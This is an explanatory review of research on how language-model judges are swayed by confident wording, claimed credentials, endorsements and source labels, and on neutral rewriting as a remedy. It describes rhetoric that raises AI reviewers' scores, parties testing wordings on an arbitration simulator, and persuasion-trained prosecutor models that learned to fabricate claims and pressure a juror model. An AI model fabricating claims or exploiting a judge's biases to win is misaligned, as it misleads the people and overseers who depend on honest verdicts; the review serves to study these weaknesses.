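# Confident assertion and claimed expertise before language-model judges, and what remains of them after rewriting

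## Model judges, party statements and neutral rewriting

A model judge is a language model used to score, compare or decide between statements or pieces of work. The practice grew out of AI development, where human assessors are slow and costly, and older automatic measures, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended writing. A language model can follow written criteria and apply them to any number of texts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verdicts are now used to rank models, provide rewards for training new ones and filter machine-written training data.

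Model judges have also begun to read texts by people who want a particular verdict. Priest (2026) notes in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* that companies increasingly use language models to sort and settle consumer complaints. In 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced a system for two-party construction disputes that turn on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). Under the procedure described in the Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, each party must opt in, submit its claims and evidence, and confirm that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI then analyses the case and drafts an award, which the parties do not see. A human arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the final decision.

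### Forms of judging

A model judge can score one statement alone (pointwise judging) or choose between two (pairwise judging). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for both. The pointwise prompt asks for reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pairwise prompt shows two responses to the same question and asks which is better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models agree more closely with human assessors when they compare than when they score. A dispute between two parties is naturally pairwise, although a designer could have the model score each side separately and then compare the scores.

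*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines pairwise judging as scoring both responses and picking the one with the higher score. Suppose, under this idealised definition, that a confident tone adds an amount *d* to one party's score. A pointwise judge would report the higher score, but a pairwise judge would change its verdict only if that party had been behind by less than *d*. The number of changed verdicts therefore depends partly on how close the cases were.

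Judges also differ in what they can consult. You et al. write the simplest kind as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is any material supplied with it (criteria, a reference answer, a case file) and ŷ is the verdict. Such a judge can use only x, C and what the model learned in training. A judge with tools can also run code, query a database or retrieve a document before it decides. If a party to a building dispute claims to be an engineer, a judge without tools has only the party's word for it, while a judge with access to a register of licensed engineers could check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that judges rely on what they find.

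Finally, a judge may decide once or hear a further argument after deciding. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses several such arrangements with the same legal cases. In one, the judge reads arguments from two opposing advocates and then decides. In another, it first decides on the facts alone and then receives a single argument for the opposite result. That argument comes either in a fresh prompt that omits the earlier decision or in a continuing conversation where the judge can see its own first answer.

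### The incentive to sound certain and expert

In Suttle and Lillis's account of the judicial role, someone who never changes their mind on hearing a strong argument is a bad judge, and so is someone who sides with whichever advocate is more convincing. Parties know that they are writing for a reader who can be persuaded, and they risk nothing by adding "definitely" to a sentence when nobody will check. If the judge gives any weight to tone, a party who writes cautiously is at a disadvantage, even when the caution honestly reflects what that party knows.

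In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 120 conference submissions to present the same work more assertively or more cautiously. Averaged over five AI reviewers, assertive framing of the claims and their novelty raised the overall score by about 0.2 points, and cautious framing lowered it by about 0.35. The effect varied considerably between reviewers, so assertive framing would not reliably raise a score, but on these averages an author would have little reason to volunteer doubts.

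This pressure can come from training, without anyone intending to deceive. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model acted as juror and reported the probability of conviction after each speech. The prosecutors were rewarded for raising that probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a sceptical juror, they went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps, and they also began urging the juror outright to change its belief. Honest strategies such as logical appeal were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Any agent trained to win before a model judge is under similar pressure.

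Parties may soon be able to test which wording works better. The American Arbitration Association (2026) has released a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a non-binding decision. The Association offers it for planning strategy and settling early, but a party could also submit the same facts in two wordings and keep the one that did better.

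### A dispute about a leak

Consider a homeowner and a contractor who disagree about why water came through a roof. The homeowner blames the flashing, the material that seals the joints of a roof, and writes:

> As a structural engineer with twenty years' experience, I can tell you the leak was definitely caused by the contractor's flashing. Any competent inspector would agree.

The contractor writes:

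> I think the leak may have come from the skylight, which was already cracked.

A model judge has to decide between them. Four cues could move it, apart from anything the parties say about the roof:

- Stated certainty is how sure a speaker sounds of a claim, which words like "definitely" raise and words like "I think" and "may" lower.
- Claimed expertise is a speaker's unverified statement of their own credentials or experience.
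- Endorsement is a report that some other person, usually an expert, holds the claim to be true.
- Pushback is a challenge to an answer or verdict the model has already given.

The homeowner's two sentences contain the first three. Pushback would occur only if the judge ruled for the contractor and the homeowner wrote back to object.

### Neutral rewriting

If tone sways the judge, one remedy is to remove it by restyling each statement before the judge reads it. Restyling means changing a statement's wording and tone while keeping its meaning, and a second language model can do it cheaply. Part of the reason for restyling is that judges respond strongly to appearance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five models much preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to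 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time.

Priest tested neutral rewriting on real complaints to a US consumer-finance regulator. A model first rewrote each complaint in a plain, polite, chronological style, and a judge then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, rewriting cut the advantage of college-educated writing styles by 94% and that of higher-status styles by 87%, and the judge remained about as responsive to the facts as before. With a second judge, Jev, which returns a probability for each remedy, two of the small gaps between groups changed direction instead of closing. Rewriting did not make individual decisions detectably more stable, and different versions of the same complaint still received different outcomes. These results concern grammar, vocabulary and politeness more than certainty or expertise.

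Priest told the rewriting model to preserve every fact, claim and request, including its strength and certainty. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), by contrast, neutralises sentences from peer reviews so that a reader cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. Its prompts forbid the first person, emphatic adjectives, modal hedges (words like "may" and "might") and any evaluative stance. A reviewer's advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one component of a system at a time) becomes a flat statement that the reviewed paper has none.

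Both procedures count as neutral rewriting, but they would treat the dispute about the leak quite differently. Under Priest's instruction, the homeowner should still sound sure and the contractor unsure, only in plainer language. Under the stricter rules, both would make flat assertions, so the contractor would claim more than they originally wrote. Neither instruction makes clear whether a rewriter should treat the twenty years' experience as a manner of speaking or as a fact about the homeowner. Before we can say whether restyling protects a model judge, we therefore need to know which cues a rewriting model removes and which it leaves when it neutralises the wording.

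### How a matched-pair test works

Measuring a cue's influence requires an experiment, because in ordinary texts the cues correlate with quality. Li and colleagues point out that stronger papers often also have more polished and confident presentation, so a judge that favours confident papers may just be favouring good ones. The same is likely to hold in disputes, where the party with better evidence has more reason to sound sure.

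Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise technique, in which listeners assess the same content spoken in different ways. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for model judges. The judge receives an instruction I, a question Q and two responses, R₁ and R₂, and returns a verdict y. The experimenter then applies a modification g to one response, presents I, Q, R₁ and g(R₂), and records the new verdict ŷ. In one of the paper's examples, g adds an invented book citation to the weaker of two answers. The modification must be strong enough to notice but leave the response's meaning and correctness unchanged. If y and ŷ then differ, the cue is the likely cause.

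In the leak example, one pair would be the homeowner's statement with and without "definitely". A second pair would differ only in the opening phrase about engineering, and a third only in the sentence about inspectors. The contractor's statement stays the same in every pair. Experimenters can also leave both statements unchanged and put the cue in the surrounding material. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this with a note that most people favour the wrong answer.

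Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a prompt that turns a wrong answer into "a statement of absolute certainty from an expert" without altering its core claim or adding sources. This raises the certainty and adds an expert's voice at the same time, so if the verdict changes, we cannot tell which of them caused it.

Where the right answer is known, the experimenter can count harmful flips, which are verdicts that were correct without the cue and become wrong with it. Brown and colleagues run the judge three times without the cue and take the majority verdict, then three times with a cue that points the opposite way. To get the harmful flip rate, they divide the number of harmful flips by the number of verdicts that were correct without the cue. If a judge gets 80 cases out of 100 right and 12 of those 80 become wrong with the cue, the rate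 is 15%. A cue can also produce helpful flips, from wrong to right, so overall accuracy may change little even when there are many flips of both kinds.

Some verdicts would have changed even without the cue being tested. When Priest gave Jev exactly the same text twice, its preferred remedy differed 2.5% of the time. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the result changed in between 11% and 58% of trials, depending on the model. Rewording also adds noise, which is a serious problem for any study of restyling. Priest compared the probabilities Jev gave to pairs of rewrites by different models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the two sets was 0.091 when both rewrites imitated the same kind of writer and 0.092 when they imitated different kinds. Nearly all the difference therefore came from the rewording itself, whatever social style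 it conveyed. A sound test compares the version with the cue against both the original and another rewrite without the cue. It also needs evidence that the judge responds to things that should matter. Priest obtained this by editing the facts of some complaints, which changed the remedies.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most experiments of this kind use grading and question answering. Ye and colleagues drew on school mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, among others. Such questions are attractive because they have an answer key, which makes a harmful flip easy to identify. Suttle and Lillis observe that research on how arguments influence language models has typically used factual, moral or policy questions and one persuader at a time.

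Few studies use real disputes, which seldom have a known correct answer. *DRAssist* (2025) asked models to name the stronger party in car-insurance and domain-name disputes, which tests how they assess a whole case, not how they respond to tone. *Judge AI* (2026) covered only a handful of models and a single case. Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the human judges had split, but language models wrote the arguments. The complaints in Priest's study are real, but models rewrote them to vary the writer's apparent age, location, education and status, and the study did not test certainty or expertise separately. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on actual construction awards, but the early test results it cites are about speed and cost, with cases resolved 20% to 25% faster and savings of 35% or more. Most of the available numbers come from model judges that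 were grading answers to questions, and how far they apply to a case like the leak, where two parties have money at stake, is partly a guess.

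## Stated certainty: hedges, boosters and bare assertion

The homeowner in the leak dispute could have made the same accusation at three levels of certainty:

- Hedge: "The flashing may have caused the leak."
- Bare assertion: "The flashing caused the leak."
- Booster: "The flashing definitely caused the leak."

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. A booster strengthens it, and a bare assertion has neither. Researchers often use word lists to find these markers automatically. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" as boosters. It ignores a marker that closely follows a negation, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster.

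Word lists still misclassify sentences. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes an interview answer that begins "I think for everyone". A keyword count labelled the answer emphatic because it contains "everyone", although "I think" presents the whole, very long sentence as personal opinion. Adding "I think" to the list of hedges would help a little, but a list cannot show how much of a sentence a hedge covers.

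The effect of stated certainty on a judge is also easy to confuse with the effects of length and fluency. Every marker adds words, and judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* found that three of its five judges favoured longer answers even when the extra text was filler, while Claude mildly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly indifferent. Markers can also make a sentence clumsy, so a judge may be reacting to poor fluency.

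How sure people sound is also distinct from how often they are right. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) cite research in which women hedged slightly more than men in job interviews (22.1 against 20.3 hedges per thousand words), and say such differences persist after accounting for confidence and expertise. In the two main experiments below, the researchers attached the markers to right and wrong answers alike, so the markers carry no information about reliability. In both, they assume that a hedge doesn't change whether an answer is correct, though it is disputable whether hedges are part of a statement's meaning.

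### Judges that marked down both hedges and boosters

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark for how such markers affect model judges. Its pointwise part has 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, which people had already marked right or wrong. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and labeled the candidate correct or incorrect. The researchers had GPT-4o add a booster or a hedge to each answer, then checked the wording by hand. They took the markers from the twenty boosters and twenty hedges that language models produce most often. The most common boosters were "I am confident" and "I am certain", and the most common hedges were "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain".

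For 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, the five judges accepted these percentages:

| Judge | Bare assertion | Booster | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4-turbo, accepted bare assertions most often and hedged answers least often. With GPT-4o, hedging changed 19.4% of these answers from accepted to rejected and only 0.4% from rejected to accepted. Hedging also made most judges better at rejecting wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were bare and 87.2% when they were hedged, but it seems to have treated a hedge as a reason to reject any answer, right or wrong.

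Nine human judges, three for each version of 100 answers, showed no comparable penalty. They were right 87.3% of the time with both bare assertions and boosters, and 87.0% with hedges. The sample is small, but a penalty as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up.

Some of EMBER's hedges are much stronger than the contractor's "I think" and "may". About a tenth of its hedges are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and nearly 7% are "seems unlikely". Attaching "seems unlikely" to an answer comes close to denying it, so a judge could fairly mark it down. The figures for hedges therefore probably overstate the penalty for a mild one.

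EMBER's pairwise part has 823 items, each with an instruction, a correct response and an incorrect one. The judge had no reference answer and saw each pair in both orders. When neither response had a hedge or a booster, GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time. Adding a hedge to the correct response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 88.3%, and adding a booster instead lowered it to 90.9%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8% with the hedge, which is worse than guessing, and to 67.4% with the booster.

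A bare assertion can thus do better than one with "I am certain", even when it is wrong. When the correct response was hedged, all five judges chose the wrong response more often if it was bare than if it had a booster. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the bare version 42.0% of the time and the boosted version 36.6%, while GPT-4o chose them 11.7% and 9.7% of the time. With judges like these, the homeowner would benefit from deleting "definitely". A rewriting model that deleted it but kept the contractor's "I think" would help the homeowner, who had overstated their case.

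Part of the booster penalty may come from awkward wording. One of EMBER's examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a judge could mark down for its phrasing rather than its certainty. The hedging penalty is harder to dismiss because it was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

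### A penalty that vanished and a preference that stayed

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to test whether the hedging penalty also occurs in other languages. They began with a pilot of 80 answers to five factual questions, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of the correct answers when they were bare assertions and 60% when hedged.

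When they read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They wrote simpler templates, added automatic quality checks and built a much larger benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain. It has 320 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer appears in a bare and a hedged version in all four language varieties, for a total of 5,120 items. The hedges are mild, such as "I think" and "probably", and there are no boosters.

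The pointwise penalty for hedging disappeared. GPT-4o-mini, again given a reference answer, accepted 99.84% of correct bare answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in the whole set, seven of them on a question where the benchmark counted "Luna" as wrong for "Moon".

Datta and Baitalik plausibly attribute much of the pilot's result to the faulty templates, but the pilot was also tiny. Five questions in four varieties give 20 correct bare answers and 20 correct hedged ones, so the percentages amount to 19 acceptances against 12. The final benchmark changed both the questions and the templates, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from each.

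Pairwise judging gave a very different picture. The judge saw the reference answer and two candidates in random order, and could choose the more correct one or declare a tie. Each row below covers 1,280 comparisons:

| Candidates | Bare answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Bare and wrong, hedged and correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

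When both answers were correct, the judge almost always picked the bare answer over the hedged one, even though it could have correctly called a tie. But it almost never picked a wrong bare answer over a correct hedged one. Datta and Baitalik conclude that the judge used assertiveness as a tie-breaker. They also suggest a more mundane explanation: on short factual questions, a bare answer looks more like the reference answer, and the judge may have picked the closer match. They tested one judge with one prompt, so the near-unanimous results may be specific to that setup.

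### Why comparison exposes the cue

Hedging can appear to have no effect on a judge in one test and a large effect on the same judge in another. Suppose again that a confident tone adds *d* points to an answer's score. In a pointwise test with a yes-or-no verdict, a plainly correct answer scores so far above the threshold for acceptance that the judge accepts both the confident and the hedged versions, and the test doesn't detect the advantage.

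In a pairwise test, two equally good answers differ only by *d*, so the bare one wins every time, however small *d* is. This fits the first row of the table, and also the third if a correct answer outscores a wrong one by more than *d*. The second row fits less well, since the judge usually declared a tie between two wrong answers, perhaps because neither could sensibly be called more correct.

On this account, a finer scale should reveal the advantage even when a judge sees one answer at a time. Kharchenko and colleagues had seven models score interview answers on a five-point rubric, and the hedged versions averaged 2.610 against 3.276 for the confident ones. That is about 20% lower (the paper's figure of 25.6% takes roughly the hedged score as its base). Interview questions have no reference answer, so tone can affect the score more. An interviewer may also count clear communication as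 part of the job, and some of the hedges, such as "sort of" and "kind of", could make the content itself vaguer. The result shows that judges can penalize hedging even when they score answers one at a time, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty is a mistake.

Comparing responses may also change which qualities influence a judge's choice. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an interviewer who compares two engineers and picks the more fluent speaker over the better engineer. The paper tested judges on 319 pairs in which the worse response looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 78% of the time when it scored each response separately and 68% when it compared them. On ordinary pairs, it did better by comparing (67%) than by scoring separately (62%), so comparison has advantages when neither response was written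 to deceive.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that judges gave for wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaws of the response it then chose. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate assessment of each response before comparing them, its score on the deceptive pairs rose back to 78%. These pairs test superficial polish in general, and stated certainty is only one possible form of it.

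Pairwise comparison does not increase the effect of every cue. In EMBER, hedging lowered GPT-4o's performance as a judge by 19 points when it graded GPT-4's correct answers one at a time, but by only 5 points in pairwise judging, although the two parts used different tasks.

Disputes between two parties, however, are often close. If the evidence about the flashing and the skylight looks about even, a small preference for the homeowner's plainer statement could decide the case. GPT-4o-mini chose a wrong bare answer only twice in 1,280 comparisons, but that is limited reassurance because it had been given the right answer. Nobody can give a judge a reference answer for what caused the leak. EMBER's pairwise judges had no reference answer either, and in their comparisons hedging did make wrong answers win more often. The analogy is still imperfect, because the homeowner and the contractor disagree,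 whereas two correct answers to a factual question agree.

### Two experiments where confidence did little

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that a text's style had little effect on models' answers. They collected web pages that give conflicting answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting each answer and had it answer yes or no from those two texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supports.

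They then had another model edit the paragraphs that supported "yes". One edit made the text extremely confident, another made it sound more objective, and a third added scientific references. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the stylistic edits had little effect or lowered the win rate. Making a text more obviously relevant helped much more. Its win rate rose substantially when they just added a line at the top saying that the text was about the question.

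This counts against the idea that models believe whoever sounds surest. It is consistent with EMBER, where boosters also had a neutral or negative effect. Wan and colleagues did not test hedges, and their web paragraphs differ in many ways besides tone, so few of the contests would have been near-ties. Their models, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now old.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, asked whether an assertive statement does more to move a model away from what it learned in training. They put a sentence before a question, in a plain version ("The capital of X is Y") and an assertive one ("Definitely, the capital of X is Y"). They did this for 122 kinds of fact and six sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research. Their persuasion score measures how far a context *c* shifts the model's probabilities for the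 possible answers *a* to a question *q*:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*)]

A score of zero means the context changed nothing. If the context moves a model from 50% "yes" to either 80% or 20%, the score is about 0.19, because it measures only the size of the shift.

Assertive contexts had higher persuasion scores than plain ones on yes-or-no questions, most clearly in the medium-sized models, but generally not on open questions such as "What is the capital of X?". Du and colleagues suggest that the models may simply associate the word "definitely" with the word "yes". They also found that on 59% of the open questions, but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions, contexts that persuaded the model had higher scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. This is another reason for caution, because assertiveness had its clearest effect on the type of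 question where the score was a poorer guide to whether the model had been persuaded.

### Later tests on newer models

Newer judges seem better at choosing a correct hedged answer over a wrong confident one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* gave three judges 500 such pairs, in which the correct answers began with phrases like "It is possible that" and the wrong ones claimed something was "definitively established". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. In the most similar test in EMBER, scores ranged from 52.2% for Llama-3-8B to 90.3% for GPT-4o, but the questions differ, so the comparison is rough. Without results for the unaltered answers, we also cannot tell how many of the errors the wording caused. Asking each judge to check its own verdict for bias raised the three scores to 99.4%, 96.2% and 96.2%.

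Every pair in that test had a right and a wrong answer, so it could not detect a tie-breaking preference like GPT-4o-mini's. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) comes closer, reporting that confidence cues shift both verdicts and explanations even when the judge is comparing identical summaries. The paper proposes that the judge first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score and rank from those notes alone, without changing them. This made verdicts considerably steadier when the researchers changed misleading labels attached to the summaries.

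Newer judges are also no less sensitive to tone in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often an answer's emotional tone changes a verdict, beyond what chance would produce. The rate was 17 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o, and between 29 and 38 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Emotion is a different cue from certainty, but these results make it risky to assume that newer judges will ignore a cue they haven't been tested on.

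Certainty can also reach a judge through a comment from the user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, appended remarks to a question at three levels of commitment, from "I think maybe" up to "I'm certain". They compared how often a model gave an answer when the remark favoured it and when the remark opposed it:

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | remark in favour) / P(answer | remark against)]

A score of 0 means the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the user favoured it. Scores generally rose with commitment and were highest in pairwise judging, where Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.25 (about 1.8 times as often) and Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35 (about 22 times). On debate questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move against users who sounded certain. The commitment scale has no level for bare assertion, so it cannot show whether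 "I'm certain" would have been less persuasive than a plain statement here as well.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, phrasing a user's suggested answer in 21 ways. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive phrasing, whether X was right or wrong. "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" was the most persuasive, ahead of "I am very sure". When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Many word lists would count "we think" as a hedge, so the models were evidently responding to something other than certainty. The wording of the question may explain much of the effect, since a model asked what "we" think could reasonably repeat what it has just read.

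## Claimed expertise, endorsements and source labels

Besides sounding certain, the homeowner in the leak dispute claimed twenty years' experience as a structural engineer and said that any competent inspector would agree. Researchers often call both of these "authority", along with two other cues that a judge might meet:

- Claimed expertise: "As a structural engineer, I can tell you the flashing caused the leak."
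- Endorsement: "A licensed inspector thinks the flashing caused the leak."
- Source label: a line outside the statement, such as "Statement 1 was written by a structural engineer."
- Citation: a reference to a page in a roofing manual.

The cues differ in who vouches for them. The judge has only the party's word for its claimed expertise. An endorsement adds a second person's opinion, but the judge usually hears of it from the party. A source label would normally come from whoever runs the procedure, so the judge has more reason to believe it. A citation points to a document that a judge with tools could look up.

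*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording that biases news readers, puts endorsements, inflated credentials and appeals to institutions into a single category. It counts them as a bias only where the authority replaces evidence, so quoting a scientist who reports a study's results doesn't qualify. Other papers use "authority" quite differently. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it means an expert's endorsement. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an inserted citation and calls source labels "prestige". Two papers' figures for authority bias may therefore measure very different things.

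The homeowner claimed credentials against an opponent who disagreed, and none of the experiments below tests exactly that. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) observes that research has mostly treated authority as a property of one source or response, while in a dispute the model must decide between competing claimants.

### Endorsements from four ranks of expert

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether an endorser's rank matters when the endorser gives no reasons. They had eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from one set of algebra problems, one set of law exams and two sets of medical exams. The models did not judge anyone else's answers.

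Each question came in nine versions. One had no endorsement, four added an endorsement of the right answer, and four added an endorsement of a wrong one. Each endorsement was one sentence of the form "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". For medicine, the four personas were a first-year medical student, a third-year medical student, a chief medical resident and a board-certified physician.

The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, one of the medical sets. (This was a small distilled version with 8 billion parameters, not the full model.) It answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without an endorsement. The table shows how each endorser changed its accuracy, where 0.1 is ten percentage points, and how wrong endorsements changed its entropy:

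| Endorser | Accuracy, endorser right | Accuracy, endorser wrong | Entropy, endorser wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −0.127 | −0.019 | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −0.049 | −0.033 | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | +0.116 | −0.093 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 | −0.261 |

A physician's endorsement raised the model's accuracy to about 92% when the physician was right and lowered it to about 19% when the physician was wrong. Wrong physicians also lowered the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over the possible answers, so the model became more confident as it became less accurate. Wrong endorsers of lower rank raised entropy slightly.

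Mammen and colleagues describe the model's response to expertise as a gradient, but in this example most of the change comes at the highest level of expertise. A wrong opinion from a chief resident lowered accuracy by 9 points, and one from a physician lowered it by 36. A correct opinion from a first-year student also lowered accuracy, by almost 13 points, although Mammen and colleagues call this effect "near zero" in the text. The model may have treated a beginner's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer.

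Some of this deference could be sensible. Deferring to a physician is reasonable for a model that gets half the questions right, and the model had no information that the experimenters had made physicians wrong as often as students. Either way, it followed the job title without any argument to assess.

Adding any endorsement may change a model's behaviour, whoever gives it. Qwen-2.5-14B became 18 points more accurate on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, which is hard to explain as deference or distrust of students. Perhaps the extra line just made it clearer what kind of answer to give. Comparing two endorsers is therefore safer than comparing an endorser with no endorsement.

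Second, Mammen and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters without having the models write anything. They conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as others. But if those models had no chance to reason before answering, the experiment can't show whether reasoning would have protected them.

### Expert style and expert labels inside a model

Mammen and colleagues also looked for the source of this deference inside the models. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can sometimes link a property of a text to a direction in these activations, then add or subtract that direction to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is called steering. The experiment had four steps:

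1. They took about 30 questions per field and prepared correct answers in the style of each rank, without any label saying who was speaking. In one expert-style answer, the legal term *mens rea* refers to "the requisite mental state or criminal intent". The novice's version begins, "It's basically just a fancy way of saying".
2. They ran the answers in the highest and lowest styles through the model and recorded its activations at every layer.
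3. For each layer *l*, they subtracted the average activation for the *N* novice-style answers from the average for the *N* expert-style ones: v*ₗ* = (1/*N*) Σ a*ₗ*(expert style) − (1/*N*) Σ a*ₗ*(novice style).
4. They subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it answered medical questions on which a board-certified physician had endorsed a wrong answer.

Accuracy recovered towards the level it had without an endorsement. Adding the direction instead made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. The intervention worked best in the middle layers, though the paper calls that part of the analysis preliminary.

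The direction came only from writing style, whereas the endorsements differed only in a job title. If changing the activations linked to writing style also changes the model's response to job titles, the model may represent expert prose and expert titles partly in the same way, as Mammen and colleagues conclude.

Other explanations are possible. The expert-style answers are also more formal, more precise and sometimes more informative, so the direction could represent any of those qualities. Subtracting it might also make a model less responsive to hints in general. The paper does not rule this out, because it does not report how the subtraction affects students' endorsements or correct endorsements, or whether subtracting a random direction of the same size has a similar effect.

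In their study of judges, Xu and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind of cue, using only cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points out of ten. For three kinds of unfavourable cue, adding the direction to an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from an altered answer brought the score close to the original. A random direction of equal size had far less effect. A direction computed for a different cue had 40% to 50% of the effect of the right one, so the cues seem to overlap inside the judge but differ. Xu and colleagues say that the directions are sufficient to control the scores but may not be the only route by which a cue affects them.

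A rewriting model might delete "as a structural engineer" from the homeowner's statement but keep an engineer's vocabulary. If models represent expert style and expert credentials in much the same way, the judge might still respond as if an engineer had written the statement. Neither study measured whether expert style changes a verdict when no credentials are mentioned.

### Labels that say who wrote an answer

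The next experiments tested source labels on models acting as judges. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each judge chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. Below the two texts, the prompt included source labels such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field."

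The researchers then swapped the labels. Their verdict shift rate is the change in how often the judge picks the first response. *The Silent Judge*, a precursor by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), gives the underlying figures for GPT-4o on factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first response 62% of the time when that response had the expert label and the second came from an unknown source. It chose the first response 44% of the time when the labels were reversed, a verdict shift of 18 points.

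Swapping moves the label from one response to the other, so the 18-point shift includes the label's advantage twice. If the label would help either response equally, it adds about 9 points to a response's chance of winning. More than 18 verdicts in 100 may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure.

Both papers report the same ranking of source labels: expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for ranking "expert" first is thin, because the researchers tested that label only with GPT-4o, only on the factual questions and only against "unknown". It ranks above "human" because its shift against "unknown" was 18 points, compared with 7 for "human". The evidence for the lower ranks is broader, but the effects can be small. For example, GPT-4o's shift in favour of a language model over an unknown source was 4 points on both kinds of text.

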